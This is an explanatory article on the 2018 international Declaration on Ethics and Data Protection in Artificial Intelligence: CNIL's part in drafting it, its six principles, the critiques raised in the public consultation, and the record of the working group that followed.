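# CNIL and the 2018 Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence

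## What is the declaration, and what part did CNIL play in it?

The International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners (ICDPPC) adopted the *Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* at its annual meeting in Brussels on 23 October 2018. The Conference is the worldwide body of data protection authorities, the independent public bodies that supervise how organisations handle personal data. In the six-page declaration, its members endorsed six principles for artificial intelligence and set up a permanent working group to promote them. The title page lists France's CNIL, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) and Italy's Garante as authors.

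A French law of January 1978 created CNIL, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés. CNIL's *Rapport d'activité 2018* lists 199 posts, a budget of €17.6 million and 11,077 complaints, about a third more complaints than the year before. The increase came after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. This EU law lets authorities like CNIL fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

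The EDPS has a narrower remit. It is "the data protection authority of the EU institutions" (EDPS, 2023), so it supervises bodies such as the European Commission and leaves companies to the national authorities. Giovanni Buttarelli held the office in 2018. Before moving to Brussels, he had written the foundations of Italy's data protection law, according to the news site Eunews (2018).

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali is CNIL's Italian counterpart. Antonello Soro, its president at the time, presented the authority's account of 2018 at the Chamber of Deputies in Rome as the board's term was ending (Soro, 2019, *Relazione annuale 2018*).

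### A conference of regulators

The Conference has met since 1979 and had more than 120 members by 2019, according to AFAPDP (2019), the association of French-speaking data protection authorities. It is now called the Global Privacy Assembly. The Assembly's *Adopted Resolutions*, which go back to 1989, list the 2019 meeting in Tirana as an "International Conference" and the 2020 meeting as a "Global Privacy Assembly".

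Members adopt texts in a closed session, the part of the annual meeting that only accredited members and observers may attend. One or more authorities draft a text, others may co-sponsor it, and the members then discuss it and vote. The Conference has routinely adopted texts this way since 2003, but before that it adopted them only occasionally.

None of these texts has legal force. The members are regulators whose powers come from the law of their own countries (or from EU law, in the EDPS's case), and they cannot enlarge those powers by voting at a conference. They know this, and at their 2010 meeting in Jerusalem they called for governments to hold a conference of their own and develop a binding international instrument. States can bind themselves by treaty, as many have done through the Council of Europe's Convention 108 on data protection. Nobody can be fined for going against the declaration,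 though CNIL can fine a company if the same conduct also breaks the GDPR. The text is called a "declaration" on its first page and "the present resolution" near the end, but the choice of word makes no legal difference.

### From Marrakesh to Brussels

The first recital of the declaration refers to an "initial discussion" of AI in Marrakesh two years earlier. The agenda, the ICDPPC's *38th International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners* (2016), allots five hours to robotics and AI on 17 October 2016. The organisers wanted to inform the commissioners before asking for their views. Their running order, the ICDPPC's *In-depth Discussion Sessions* (2016), begins with three forty-minute lectures: Nadia Magnenat Thalmann on the state of social robotics, the Canadian law professor Ian Kerr on how robots with human features affect privacy, and the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt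 on opacity and bias in machine learning. Each lecturer was to bring two policy challenges for the commissioners to work through in the afternoon.

The EDPS supplied a background paper. The EDPS (2016) conceded that some might find it too early for the subject, but said data protection authorities needed to start discussing it and "developing a position". It argued that a regulator would do better to examine a machine-learned algorithm's training process and training data than to look inside the black box, which would not help. The regulator might also have to build a second model to check whether the first was fair. The EDPS also saw a gap in the law. Data protection rules fall mainly on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and few of them apply to the other people who build an AI system.

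Afterwards the chair, New Zealand's privacy commissioner John Edwards, summed up the talks in the ICDPPC's *Communique on the 38th International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners* (2016). Members had heard machine learning described as "unpredictability by design", and Edwards noted how hard it is to hold anyone accountable for a decision when even the designer cannot know how the system reached it. The Conference passed four resolutions that week, none of them on AI. The 2017 meeting in Hong Kong passed a resolution on automated and connected vehicles, but the Conference still had no common position on AI as such.

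Meanwhile, CNIL ran a debate in France. The 2016 Digital Republic law had given it the task of leading a reflection on the ethical questions that digital technology raises, and it chose algorithms as the subject for 2017. It invited organisations to hold their own debates and send in the results, rather than appointing a committee of experts. Sixty partners, including trade unions and an insurers' federation, held 45 events with about 3,000 participants. CNIL also held a day in Montpellier at which 37 citizens worked through case studies.

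In December, Demiaux and Si Abdallah (2017) published the report, *Comment permettre à l'homme de garder la main ?*, in which they drew two "founding principles" from the debate. The first, *loyauté*, broadened a principle that France's Conseil d'État had already proposed for online platforms. Under their version, an algorithm should not betray the people it serves, as consumers or as citizens, whether or not it processes personal data. They acknowledged that a designer may act in good faith and still release a machine-learning system that discriminates, because nobody foresaw the correlations it would pick up. Their second principle, *vigilance*, addresses systems of that kind. It requires everyone along the "algorithmic chain", from developer to end user, to keep questioning what the system does, because its behaviour can change and because each person in a long chain tends to assume that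 somebody else is responsible.

The EDPS had started work on ethics even earlier, with a September 2015 opinion called *Towards a new digital ethics*. It then worked with a group of ethics experts, and according to an earlier report in Eunews (2018), that work was to end with the October 2018 conference. The EDPS won the right to host the conference with a project on ethics, dignity and respect. In its annual report for 2017, the EDPS (2018) said it hoped to use the event to prepare data protection authorities for a leading role in the responsible development of AI. So at least two of the declaration's three authors already had programmes of their own going into 2018.

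### How much of the wording is CNIL's?

CNIL changed the English names of its French principles. The web page *How can humans keep the upper hand?* (CNIL, 2017), dated 15 December, calls them "loyalty and vigilance". Another version of *How can humans keep the upper hand?* (CNIL, 2017), dated 26 December, calls them "fairness" and "continued attention and vigilance". The declaration uses the second pair, or something very close to it.

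| | CNIL, on its 2017 report | ICDPPC, declaration of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| First principle | "A principle of fairness" | "in accordance with the fairness principle" |
| Effects on groups | "not only their personal outcomes but their collective ones" | "the collective impact on groups and on society at large" |
| Second principle | "continued attention and vigilance" | "Continued attention and vigilance, as well as accountability" |
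| Who is responsible | "every single player (designers, companies, users)" | "the whole chain of actors and stakeholders" |

The match on fairness proves little by itself. Fairness is a basic rule of the GDPR, whose French text uses the adjective *loyale* for it, and any European authority might have put it first. The declaration also includes purpose limitation in its fairness principle, which CNIL's summary of *loyauté* does not. Under this rule, an organisation may not use personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for. The declaration has no counterpart to CNIL's boldest line, that the users' interest "must prevail in any case".

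The phrase "continued attention and vigilance" is much better evidence of CNIL's influence. It is not a term of data protection law, and it reads like the translation it is. CNIL was using it by 25 May 2018, when it published the English edition of the report. Five months later, the same four words opened the declaration's second principle, and it is hard to see how that could have happened unless someone took them from CNIL. The emphasis on collective effects also suggests CNIL's influence. A smaller similarity is that CNIL had recommended ethics committees in companies, and the declaration suggests "independent ethics committees".

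This supports the view that CNIL shaped the first two principles, but it does not show that CNIL shaped the whole text. The other principles cover matters such as transparency, privacy by design and biased data, all of which the EDPS had raised in its Marrakesh paper. Even the declaration's concern with the whole chain of actors has a precedent in that paper, where the EDPS remarked on rules that apply only to the controller.

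### Who held which position

Besides its authorship, CNIL could draw on the positions of its head, Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin. She chaired the Conference's Executive Committee until the Brussels meeting and, until February 2018, the Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU data protection authorities. In March, CNIL announced that it would broaden the debate on AI governance, according to Mondaq's *CNIL issues 2018 priorities and concerns* (2018). CNIL's *Algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2018), which announced the English edition of its own report, then described the October conference as an opportunity to further worldwide reflection on "the model of an ethical AI".

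In the foreword to CNIL's 2018 annual report, Marie-Laure Denis, who succeeded Falque-Pierrotin, wrote that CNIL had worked hard on the Conference's future and proposed a common position on AI while presiding over the Conference. This is the most direct statement on record of CNIL's role, but it comes from CNIL itself. In its report on the same year, the EDPS credited the world's data protection authorities collectively with opening the way to an examination of AI's human impact.

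The EDPS had a different kind of influence as host. It was the first EU institution the Conference had chosen for that role, according to the ICDPPC's *The highlights*. The EDPS made the organisational and policy decisions for Brussels, while Bulgaria's authority co-hosted and ran parallel events in Sofia, according to the conference website, the ICDPPC's *40th International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners* (2018). The theme of the public days, digital ethics, was the EDPS's own subject.

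There is very little evidence of the Garante's part in the declaration. It is named on the title page, and a news item by the IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, lists it as co-author with CNIL and the EDPS. CNIL, the EDPS and Hong Kong's commissioner became co-chairs of the working group when it formed, but the Garante did not, according to the ICDPPC's *Report on 2019 Activities / 2019-2021 Forward Looking Plan* (2019). No published record shows which of the three co-authors wrote which passage, so the Garante may have drafted a third of the declaration or merely approved it.

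### The closed session of 22 and 23 October

Members met at the Palais d'Egmont on a Monday and the following morning. AI was one of the Conference's main subjects that year, but the programme from the ICDPPC (2018) gives "Ethics and data protection in artificial intelligence" a single slot, after lunch on Monday. Monday morning goes to governance and the future of the Conference, on which CNIL and its Canadian counterpart had led the work. Members voted on Tuesday. The official summary of decisions by the ICDPPC (2018) lists the declaration as "adopted", with no count of votes or abstentions.

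The closed session drew 236 delegates from 76 countries, according to the ICDPPC's closing press release, which called the declaration "a landmark text". A public event on digital ethics began the next day in the European Parliament, with 1,132 delegates by the count of the EDPS (2018). Those delegates had no vote on the declaration, and most of them were not in the closed session. Agence Europe's *Time has come to have a code of ethics for digital world* credits "the conference participants" with adopting the declaration, a phrase that could be taken to include them.

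Three authorities wrote the declaration, and fourteen others co-sponsored it. Eight co-sponsors were European (Belgium, Germany, Hungary, Ireland, Norway, Poland, Switzerland and the United Kingdom), four came from the Americas (Argentina, Mexico, Canada's federal commissioner and Quebec's commission), and two came from Asia (Hong Kong and the Philippines). None came from Africa or Oceania. The US Federal Trade Commission, which had abstained on two of the 2016 resolutions, was not a co-sponsor either.

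These seventeen names are those who backed the text before the vote, but the Conference as a whole adopted it. Digital Watch's *Data protection and privacy commissioners adopt declaration on ethics and AI* attributes the adoption to authorities "from over 15 countries", which looks very much like a count of the names on the title page. The Council of Europe's *Annual global conference of data protection authorities* (2018) correctly reports that "nearly a hundred" authorities adopted the declaration in a closed session.

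The ICDPPC adopted the six principles as "its core values to preserve human rights" in the development of AI. Its members also called for common international principles for governing AI, to be developed with many kinds of stakeholder and with the Conference taking part. As a first contribution, they created the permanent Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence to promote the declaration's principles among governments, standards bodies, companies, researchers and the public, and to report back regularly. The last line of the declaration opens it to public consultation, which is unusual because the members had already voted on the wording.

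## What do the six principles ask for, and what did critics say?

Each principle is a sentence about what "should" happen, followed by three to five lettered sub-points, 23 in all. The ICDPPC introduces the sub-points as examples, with "in particular by" or "including by", so an organisation could meet a principle in some other way. Canadian Lawyer's *Ethics by design* describes the principles as "necessarily pitched at a high level".

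The principles are easier to judge with an example. Suppose an employer in the EU has kept the files of everyone who applied over the past ten years. It trains a recruitment tool on those files and its own hiring decisions, then uses the tool to score new applicants.

### Who answered the consultation

The Conference invited comments on the declaration in October 2018 and, after an extension, closed the consultation on 15 February 2019. It received 17 submissions. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner wrote a draft summary of them, which the Conference attached to the working group's 2019 report. All the respondents generally supported the six principles, and most of their objections concerned particular sub-points.

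Eight submissions came from business: Aviva, AIG, Google, the Software Alliance, the European Banking Federation, AmCham EU, Bitkom and DIGITALEUROPE. The commissioner advised readers to bear that in mind. The eight are not all independent of one another. Google and Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, both belong to DIGITALEUROPE, its European counterpart. One long sentence in Bitkom (2019) matches a sentence in DIGITALEUROPE's *Response to ICDPPC public consultation on Ethics and Data Protection* (2019) except for one word.

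The commissioner classed the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL) as an academic think tank. It belongs to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, which announced the submission in *CIPL Submits Comments to ICDPPC Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection*. The other respondents were a Bavarian data protection commissioner, the Danish Business Authority, five individuals and others, and a coalition of Latin American NGOs. Nine NGOs signed the coalition's submission, according to both Al Sur's *Public consultation* and the Spanish version, ADC's *Ética y protección de datos en la inteligencia artificial* (2019), but the summary lists only eight, leaving out Idec, a Brazilian consumer institute. Nobody from the Asia-Pacific region responded.

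### Fairness

Principle 1 calls for AI that respects human rights and the fairness principle. Its first sub-point repeats the rule of purpose limitation from Article 5 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). The authorities added that the use of an AI system should also stay consistent with its original purpose, which Article 5 does not require. If the employer built its tool to rank job applicants and later used it to choose staff for redundancy, it would go against the declaration, whether or not its use of the data complied with the GDPR.

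Using old job applications to train software is harder to judge, because people sent them in to get a job and it is debatable whether training is compatible with that purpose. The declaration leaves the employer to decide, although a regulator or court may later disagree under the GDPR.

CIPL wanted a much looser rule. It suggested allowing uses that do not undermine or negate the original purpose, arguing that organisations may find unforeseen and beneficial uses for data. Once an employer has filled a vacancy, for example, hardly anything it does with the unsuccessful applicants' files could undermine the purpose for which they sent them. The NGOs also doubted that purpose limitation works well for AI, but they saw this as a danger. Even people with access to the code and data may not know how a machine-learning system will affect someone's privacy, so a company cannot properly explain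 the risks when it collects the data.

DIGITALEUROPE thought that applying data protection rules to every AI system overstated the problem, because some AI involves no personal data. The objection is reasonable, since the sub-point covers "the data" and "artificial intelligence systems" without limiting either to personal data. But it would not help the employer, whose files are full of personal data.

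The rest of principle 1 goes beyond data protection law. Members want organisations to consider "the collective impact on groups and on society at large". Bitkom asked them to amend this, because such effects would be "ambiguous and difficult to assess" and the requirement would exceed what data protection law demands. It also questioned whether data protection authorities should take on the task. (The commissioner's summary hardened this into a statement that they should not.)

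The NGOs wanted stronger wording that explicitly recognised especially vulnerable groups. They pointed to the Uruguayan interior ministry's use of PredPol, a program that identifies areas where crime is likely. Critics say such tools reproduce the biases of their training data and help justify a police presence in marginalised areas. The NGOs had similar concerns about systems for predicting teenage pregnancies in Salta, Argentina, and risks to children in Chile.

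Bitkom is right that this goes further than the law, but only partly right about the difficulty. The employer can easily count how many men and women its tool rejects, but would find it far harder to work out how such tools affect society. The members ask only that organisations take collective effects "into consideration", so an employer that considered them and changed nothing would have complied with the sub-point.

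Principle 1 also recognises a need for "boundaries on certain uses", without naming any. An employer could not learn from it whether scoring applicants' facial expressions in video interviews is acceptable. Sylvie Dufournaud, who responded as an individual, wanted the authorities to add AI's effects on employment to this principle.

### Continued attention, vigilance and accountability

Under principle 2, organisations should audit and monitor their systems, assess their impact, and periodically review their oversight arrangements. Much of this has a basis in the GDPR, which makes controllers accountable and requires impact assessments for high-risk processing. The principle goes further than the GDPR by extending responsibility to "the whole chain of actors and stakeholders". If the employer bought its tool from a supplier, both would be responsible for it, but the authorities do not explain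 how the two should divide the work.

DIGITALEUROPE and AmCham EU, which represents American companies in Europe, objected that some systems need less oversight than others. AmCham EU's *Ethics in AI* (2019) makes the same case for a "proportional, risk-based and flexible" framework. Principle 2 does not distinguish levels of risk, but its sub-points are examples without penalties, so nobody has to audit a spellchecker as strictly as a recruitment tool. A recruitment tool would also presumably rank high on any scale of risk.

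The insurer AIG noted that the principles also do not specifically address people handing over their decisions to a machine. This criticism is mostly fair. Members want people to "maintain control and understanding" of AI, and principle 3 includes the phrase "overall human control", but they never require a person to take part in a particular decision. The members returned to human oversight in 2025.

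Principle 2 also suggests independent ethics committees, which the GDPR does not require, as one option alongside "trusted third parties". Bitkom asked who would nominate the members and which countries would take part. It seems to have had an international body in mind, but the sub-point is about governance "for all relevant actors" and reads more like a committee for each organisation. Its question about nominations is stronger, because the authorities set no test of independence, so an organisation could choose and pay its own committee and still call it independent.

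The NGOs wanted independent committees to scrutinise AI that states use to set public policy, from the first concept through tendering to daily use. The declaration has no separate duties for states that use AI.

### Transparency and intelligibility

Seven of the eight business respondents commented on principle 3. It covers research into explainable AI, information suited to different audiences, and "algorithmic transparency and the auditability of systems". Its strongest demand is that organisations "always" inform people appropriately when they interact directly with an AI system or provide personal data for such a system to process.

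New applicants should therefore be told about the recruitment tool. Past applicants are not covered, because they sent their files before the tool existed and never interact with it. The GDPR protects them better, because a controller generally has to tell people before reusing their data for a new purpose.

Most of the criticism was about source code. Google said that publishing it would not necessarily clarify much and that only experts could follow it. Google also said that publication would risk malicious use and raise concerns about intellectual property, privacy and security. DIGITALEUROPE called algorithmic transparency "not a useful way to deliver understanding and accountability". Bitkom said that code changes constantly and that companies need to protect their trade secrets.

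The critics are right that code explains little about a machine-learning system, whose behaviour depends heavily on what it has learned from data. Reading the recruitment tool's code would not tell a rejected applicant why she scored badly. But the critics took "algorithmic transparency" to mean publishing source code, which the declaration does not mention. Their reading is possible because the authorities left the phrase undefined. The same sub-point calls for "meaningfulness of the information provided", which is close to DIGITALEUROPE's alternative of meaningful explanations of how a model interacts with its inputs and training data.

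CIPL thought that even explanations are practically impossible for some complex algorithms. It proposed alternatives such as human review, redress and feedback tools. A review might well help the rejected applicant more than an explanation. However, a reviewer who cannot find out why the tool gave a low score would have to judge the application from scratch, and the employer bought the tool to avoid that work.

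The NGOs mainly argued that informing individuals is not enough, though they also wanted public transparency about AI, especially from states. The commissioner's summary presents them as the other side of the debate, in favour of more transparency. Al Sur considered it unfair to make people responsible for understanding systems that even the developers find hard to understand. Someone who needs a job is also in a poor position to refuse consent. The coalition compared this with labour and consumer law, where the parties have unequal power, and wanted consent to add to an organisation's other duties, not replace them. None of this requires anyone to publish code, so Google's position on code and the NGOs' position on consent could both be right.

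### Responsible design

Principle 4, which calls for privacy by design and by default, comes closest to existing law. This means building data protection in from the start and making the most protective setting standard. Article 25 of the GDPR already requires both, in similar language. The authorities went further by asking organisations to assess and document the expected effects on society as well as on individuals, at the start of a project and throughout a system's life.

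The declaration is fairly clear that the employer should write an assessment before building the tool and update the assessment as the tool changes. It does not specify which findings should make the employer stop.

CIPL wanted the principle to refer explicitly to risk and to weigh a system's benefits against its likely harm. The principle already requires measures "proportional to the type of system", but this wording leaves out the system's benefits. In hiring, a benefit test could favour the employer, which saves recruiters' time, while applicants bear most of the harm. The Bavarian commissioner wanted more caution. He worried about organisations accumulating data up to a critical level, and recommended using impact assessments to examine what could happen when they combine datasets.

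The principle makes all this part of an "ethics by design" approach, a phrase the authorities put in quotation marks and did not define. The NGOs feared that the dominant cultures of the Global North would define it by their own values. They preferred international human rights law, which many countries have already accepted. The declaration partly reflects that preference, since it mentions human rights in this principle and in the sentence that introduces all six. DIGITALEUROPE supported ethics by design but warned against modelling it solely on privacy by design. The declaration more or less does this, since it explains ethics by design through privacy by design in all but one sub-point, on "ethical and fair use".

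### Empowerment of individuals

Most of principle 5 restates rights that the GDPR already gives people, including access to their data, erasure, and objection to processing. The declaration qualifies several of these rights with "where applicable" because the members of the conference that adopted it work under different laws. The principle also supports public engagement, for example through accessible tools. The Danish Business Authority liked this principle because empowered consumers and tech workers can demand ethical AI themselves.

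The dispute was about solely automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person that involve no human. In Article 22, the European Union gives people a right not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The declaration repeats the basic right and adds that people should have a right to challenge the decision where the basic right does not apply.

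The European Banking Federation said it was hard to tell whether Article 22 prohibits these decisions or only lets people ask for a decision made another way. If it is a prohibition, the employer may not let the tool reject anyone unaided unless an exception applies, even if no applicant complains. If it is only a right to ask, the employer may let the tool reject people until somebody objects.

The federation proposed new wording that would permit automated decisions and let people request a human review of significant ones. Regulators have tended to favor the prohibition reading instead. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* tells the public that automated processing is permitted "only" under the three exceptions. Lawyer Thomas Helbing's guide *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* also describes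 a prohibition in principle, though some scholars still defend the other reading. The declaration does not resolve the question because it repeats the disputed phrase.

A Danish respondent who signed as "Observer" warned that people stop challenging an AI system's decisions once it is in place, and called this "technological fatalism". The respondent proposed a manual decision, without algorithms, whenever the person affected challenges the result. CIPL, by contrast, asked for flexibility, arguing that some rights may need to work differently for AI, for example because deleting data can make an algorithm less accurate.

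The declaration gives a definite answer about the recruitment tool only if it rejects applicants with no human involved. Those applicants should have either the right not to be subject to that decision or the right to challenge it. The GDPR's recitals give online recruiting without human intervention as an example of a significant decision. But the authorities do not explain how much human involvement is enough, so an employer could try to avoid both rights by having a recruiter spend ten seconds approving each rejection.

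### Unlawful bias

Under principle 6, organisations should reduce "unlawful biases or discriminations" that result from the use of data in AI. They should respect human rights instruments, support research into technical remedies, and take reasonable steps to keep data "accurate, up-to-date and as complete as possible". Data protection law already requires accuracy, but whether a bias is unlawful depends mostly on discrimination law.

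The employer's biggest problem is bias in its past decisions, which accurate records would not fix. If its managers used to favour men, a tool trained on correct records of their decisions would still learn to favour men. Dufournaud came closest to this point when she warned about historical biases that people perpetuate by blindly extrapolating from past data. DIGITALEUROPE suggested larger and more representative datasets. These help when the data include too few people from some group, but adding more of the same managers' decisions would mostly repeat the same bias.

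CIPL argued that developers need access to data on gender, race and health to prevent discrimination, and it wanted the principle to encourage sharing such data. The argument is a good one, because an employer that does not know its applicants' ethnicity cannot directly compare how its tool treats different ethnic groups. But collecting this data can conflict with data minimisation, the rule that organisations should use no more personal data than they need. The GDPR gives data on race and health special protection because they are among the most damaging to misuse. The working group planned to study the conflict, and its plan put "eliminating" in quotation marks when referring to demands for more data to remove bias.

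The declaration's wording gives CIPL some support. Data should be "as complete as possible", and the text never mentions minimisation by name, although privacy by default implies it. The employer could reasonably compromise by collecting sensitive data to test the tool, keeping them separate from the recruitment files and deleting them afterwards. But it would have to work this out for itself and find a legal basis.

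### Ethics or enforcement?

On 12 June 2019, eight organisations discussed the declaration with staff from CNIL, the EDPS and Canada's privacy commissioner. The private roundtable took place in Tunis alongside RightsCon, a human rights conference that the digital rights group Access Now organises. The eight included Access Now, Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch, Wikimedia and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. The ICDPPC's notes do not identify who made which comment.

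Several participants wanted the authorities to concentrate on enforcing existing law, and one argued that new governance principles might not be necessary. Bitkom had made a related point from the business side when it asked for a clear line between ethics and legal obligations. The declaration is open to this criticism because it contains no commitment to investigate or penalise anyone. The recruitment example also supports the criticism, since the declaration's clearest guidance, on telling applicants about the tool and letting them challenge its decisions, largely overlaps with the law, while the ethical additions mostly rely on the employer's judgement.

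There is still a case for adding ethics. Chang's *A response to the use of ethics* (2021) describes it as an interim measure that data protection authorities adopted because their older principles could not deal with problems such as bias. But Chang also considers ethics "elusive to demonstrate at best" and perhaps impossible to agree on. Lane's *Clarifying Human Rights Standards Through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* is more positive, arguing that many AI governance initiatives make human rights law more certain, although companies' responsibilities still badly need clarification. The declaration adds little certainty of that kind and is more useful as a list of matters, such as effects on groups, that the authorities thought data protection law had neglected.

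A participant also asked the authorities to define "artificial intelligence", which they had not done. A definition was possible at the time, at least for a working document, since the EU's expert group on AI published one alongside its draft ethics guidelines in December 2018, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholder Consultation on Draft AI Ethics Guidelines*. IWGPDT's *Working Paper on Privacy and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from an international group that advises on data protection and technology, still found no universally accepted definition, though it did not cover ethics. The lack of a definition would matter if the employer used a simple formula that awarded points for experience and qualifications. It is unclear whether the declaration covers such a formula, but Article 22 could, because it applies to automated processing of any kind.

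Finally, participants questioned whether discrimination falls within data protection authorities' competence. The members had partly anticipated this in a recital, where they acknowledged that they needed to think about human rights more broadly and work with other authorities responsible for them. The recital gives them no new powers. If the recruitment tool rejected far more women than men, a data protection authority could examine the data and the impact assessment, but in many countries an equality body or a court would have to decide whether the employer had discriminated unlawfully.

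## What has the working group done since 2019?

The AI working group must promote the declaration's six principles among everyone who makes, regulates or uses AI, and it relies on authorities that volunteer to do so. Any authority in the Assembly may join a working group, according to the ICDPPC's guide to these groups. Most working groups last a year, but this one is permanent.

The working group's members held their first call in January 2019. The EDPS, one of the three original co-chairs with CNIL and Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, also took on the secretariat. By July 2023, only CNIL and the EDPS were still co-chairs. Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission had joined them by October 2024, and Hong Kong's commissioner had returned by July 2025, bringing the number of co-chairs to four.

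As of 2019, 19 delegations and observers had taken part in the working group or expressed an interest in it. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) lists 38 authorities and seven observers, including the OECD and the International Committee of the Red Cross. The list omits CNIL and the EDPS, which chair the group, so the total is 40 authorities. Gabon's authority was the only African member in 2021, and the group now has four African members. But the same 38 authorities were listed in 2023. Membership also does not require much activity, and only 16 members answered a survey the group sent them in 2024.

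The group met three times in 2024 and twice in the first half of 2025. Members mostly used the meetings to discuss the work plan and present what they were doing in their own jurisdictions.

The working group has done little of the promotion the declaration asked for. In 2020 the co-chairs commented on the European Commission's white paper on AI, and the EDPS joined a Council of Europe committee on AI as a non-voting participant. In 2021 and 2023 the group reported "no direct outreach activities", though individual members had spoken about its work at public events. One of these was probably a session on privacy risks in AI at the UN's Internet Governance Forum, where a speaker introduced the group to the audience, according to the transcript from IGF (2022).

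### The ten actions planned for 2019 to 2021

The group's first work programme, which the ICDPPC published in 2019, had ten actions, eight of which had a lead authority, or "rapporteur". The results below come from the group's later reports.

| Action | Rapporteur | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Report on the public consultation | Hong Kong | 2019 | Draft summary presented in 2019 |
| 2. Repository of guidance on AI | EDPS | Ongoing | Set up for members and observers |
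| 3. Repository of real cases | EDPS | First overview in 2020 | Set up, but not mentioned after 2023 |
| 4. Statement on ethics, human rights and data protection | EDPS | Draft in 2019 | Still described as future work in 2023 |
| 5. Statement on human accountability for AI | Canada, Hong Kong | 2020 | Became a resolution in 2020 |
| 6. Analysis of demands for more data to remove bias | Garante | 2020 | Became a general risk framework in 2022 |
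| 7. Resolution on data protection and AI innovation | CNIL | 2020 | No resolution; still a subject for "reflection" in 2023 |
| 8. Survey of authorities' capacity | CNIL, Greece | 2020 | Carried out in 2021 |
| 9. Analysis of human and environmental resources used in AI | None | 2021 | Partly absorbed into Action 6 |
| 10. Analysis of AI's effect on inequality | None | 2021 | Partly absorbed into Action 6 |

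Action 5 was the most successful. The group surveyed the Assembly's members in May and June 2020 and drafted a resolution, which the Assembly adopted that year. The resolution's recitals refer to the action in the group's work programme (Global Privacy Assembly, 2020).

The repositories are harder to assess because the public cannot see them. In August 2020 the EDPS sent members a form for submitting cases, and it wanted examples such as school admissions, dismissals at work and chatbots for public services. That year the group also planned to discuss publishing a selection. In 2024 it was still offering to consult the Assembly's Executive Committee about publishing the guidance, "if appropriate". In 2025 it announced that it would compile a list of all the AI guidelines that data protection authorities had issued and update it twice a year, a task that appears very similar to part of Action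 2.

Some members questioned from the start how data protection authorities could speak about environmental and economic harm, the subjects of Actions 9 and 10. When the group published its programme, no authority had volunteered to lead either action.

CNIL's own record is mixed. It had promised a resolution on why data protection is essential to sustainable digital growth and AI innovation. By spring 2021 the resolution had become a "document", and the group reported "no advance due to a lack of resources" in the Global Privacy Assembly's *Quarterly Stocktake from the GPA's Working Groups* (2021). The group also agreed not to present the item formally at that October's meeting. After the meeting it made Action 7 one of its four priorities, but in 2023 it still promised only "further reflection" on the subject.

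CNIL and its Greek counterpart carried out the capacity survey about a year late. The group had already counted it among its key outputs for 2020 in the Global Privacy Assembly's *Secretariats Compendium of all Executive Summaries and Forward Looking Plans* (2020), but members did not reply until spring 2021. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence Report* (2021) reports 38 responses, mostly from Europe, when the Assembly had roughly 130 members. The group found a fair balance of staffing and budgets among the respondents, nearly all of whom wanted authorities to share more knowledge. However, an authority with nobody working on AI may well have been less likely to reply. The survey was supposed to lead to a "gap analysis" of what authorities lacked, but the group did not mention one in its reports from 2023 to 2025.

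The delay was partly due to the pandemic, which gave the authorities a great deal of extra work. In 2020 the Assembly also gave the group a task that was not among the original ten, which was to develop principles for facial recognition together with the enforcement working group. Six authorities, including the EDPS but not CNIL, formed a joint subgroup. They surveyed the Assembly's members, received more than 35 replies, and aimed to have principles ready for adoption in 2022. One case they collected came from Brussels Airport, where the Belgian police had partly discontinued a facial recognition test because of its high error rate. The supervisory body for police data found that the system was still partly active and ordered the police to suspend the project.

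Action numbers are not a reliable way to follow the group's work from one report to the next. Actions 6, 7 and 8 kept their numbers until 2023, even though Actions 6 and 7 changed in substance. The programme had grown to eleven items by 2021, and the Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence Report* (2023) also refers to an action 13, which is probably the work on employment. In 2024 the group restarted the numbering from 1. The text can also mislead, because in 2023 the group still described the capacity survey as future work, in a paragraph it had copied almost word for word from 2020.

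### The 2022 risk management framework

Under Action 6, the Garante was originally to analyse how demands for more personal data to remove bias would affect data protection, especially data minimisation. By spring 2021 the group had extended the analysis to the other risks in the declaration, including risks to society as a whole, and also planned to cover sustainability and global inequality.

The Garante and Germany's federal authority wrote the first draft. The rapporteurs considered it Eurocentric, so the co-chairs asked for help from outside Europe. Canada's privacy commissioner joined, but nobody from the Global South had joined by July 2021. The finished framework relies on "internationally recognized privacy principles" and mentions Article 22 of the GDPR only as an example of the law in some jurisdictions, which suggests that the drafters tried to make it less Eurocentric.

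The group presented the result in 2022 as the Global Privacy Assembly's *Risks for Rights and Freedoms of Individuals Posed by Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Under this framework, anyone developing or using AI should first carry out a comprehensive data protection impact assessment, whereas the GDPR requires one only for high-risk processing. An organisation starts with the values it has to protect, which the framework groups under nine headings. Most of these are familiar from data protection law, such as purpose limitation and security.

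The organisation then defines the context: what the system does, which personal data it uses, what assumptions its designers made and whom it affects. For example, the group says a shop's product recommendations need a different assessment from a health diagnosis. The recruitment tool from the previous section would be closer to the diagnosis, because it can keep someone from getting a job.

Next, the organisation identifies the risks. The framework has ten categories, including:

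- unfair discrimination;
- lack of transparency about a system's aims or inner logic;
- exploitation of human weaknesses such as addiction;
- social harm, for example from disinformation or unlawful profiling;
- damage to sustainability, including job losses and carbon emissions.

The level of a risk depends on how likely the harmful event is and how severely it would affect people's rights and freedoms. This is the usual approach in risk management, but the group did not give a scale for either factor or a level at which an organisation must stop. Two employers could therefore agree that a recruitment tool might discriminate against women and still disagree about whether the risk was high.

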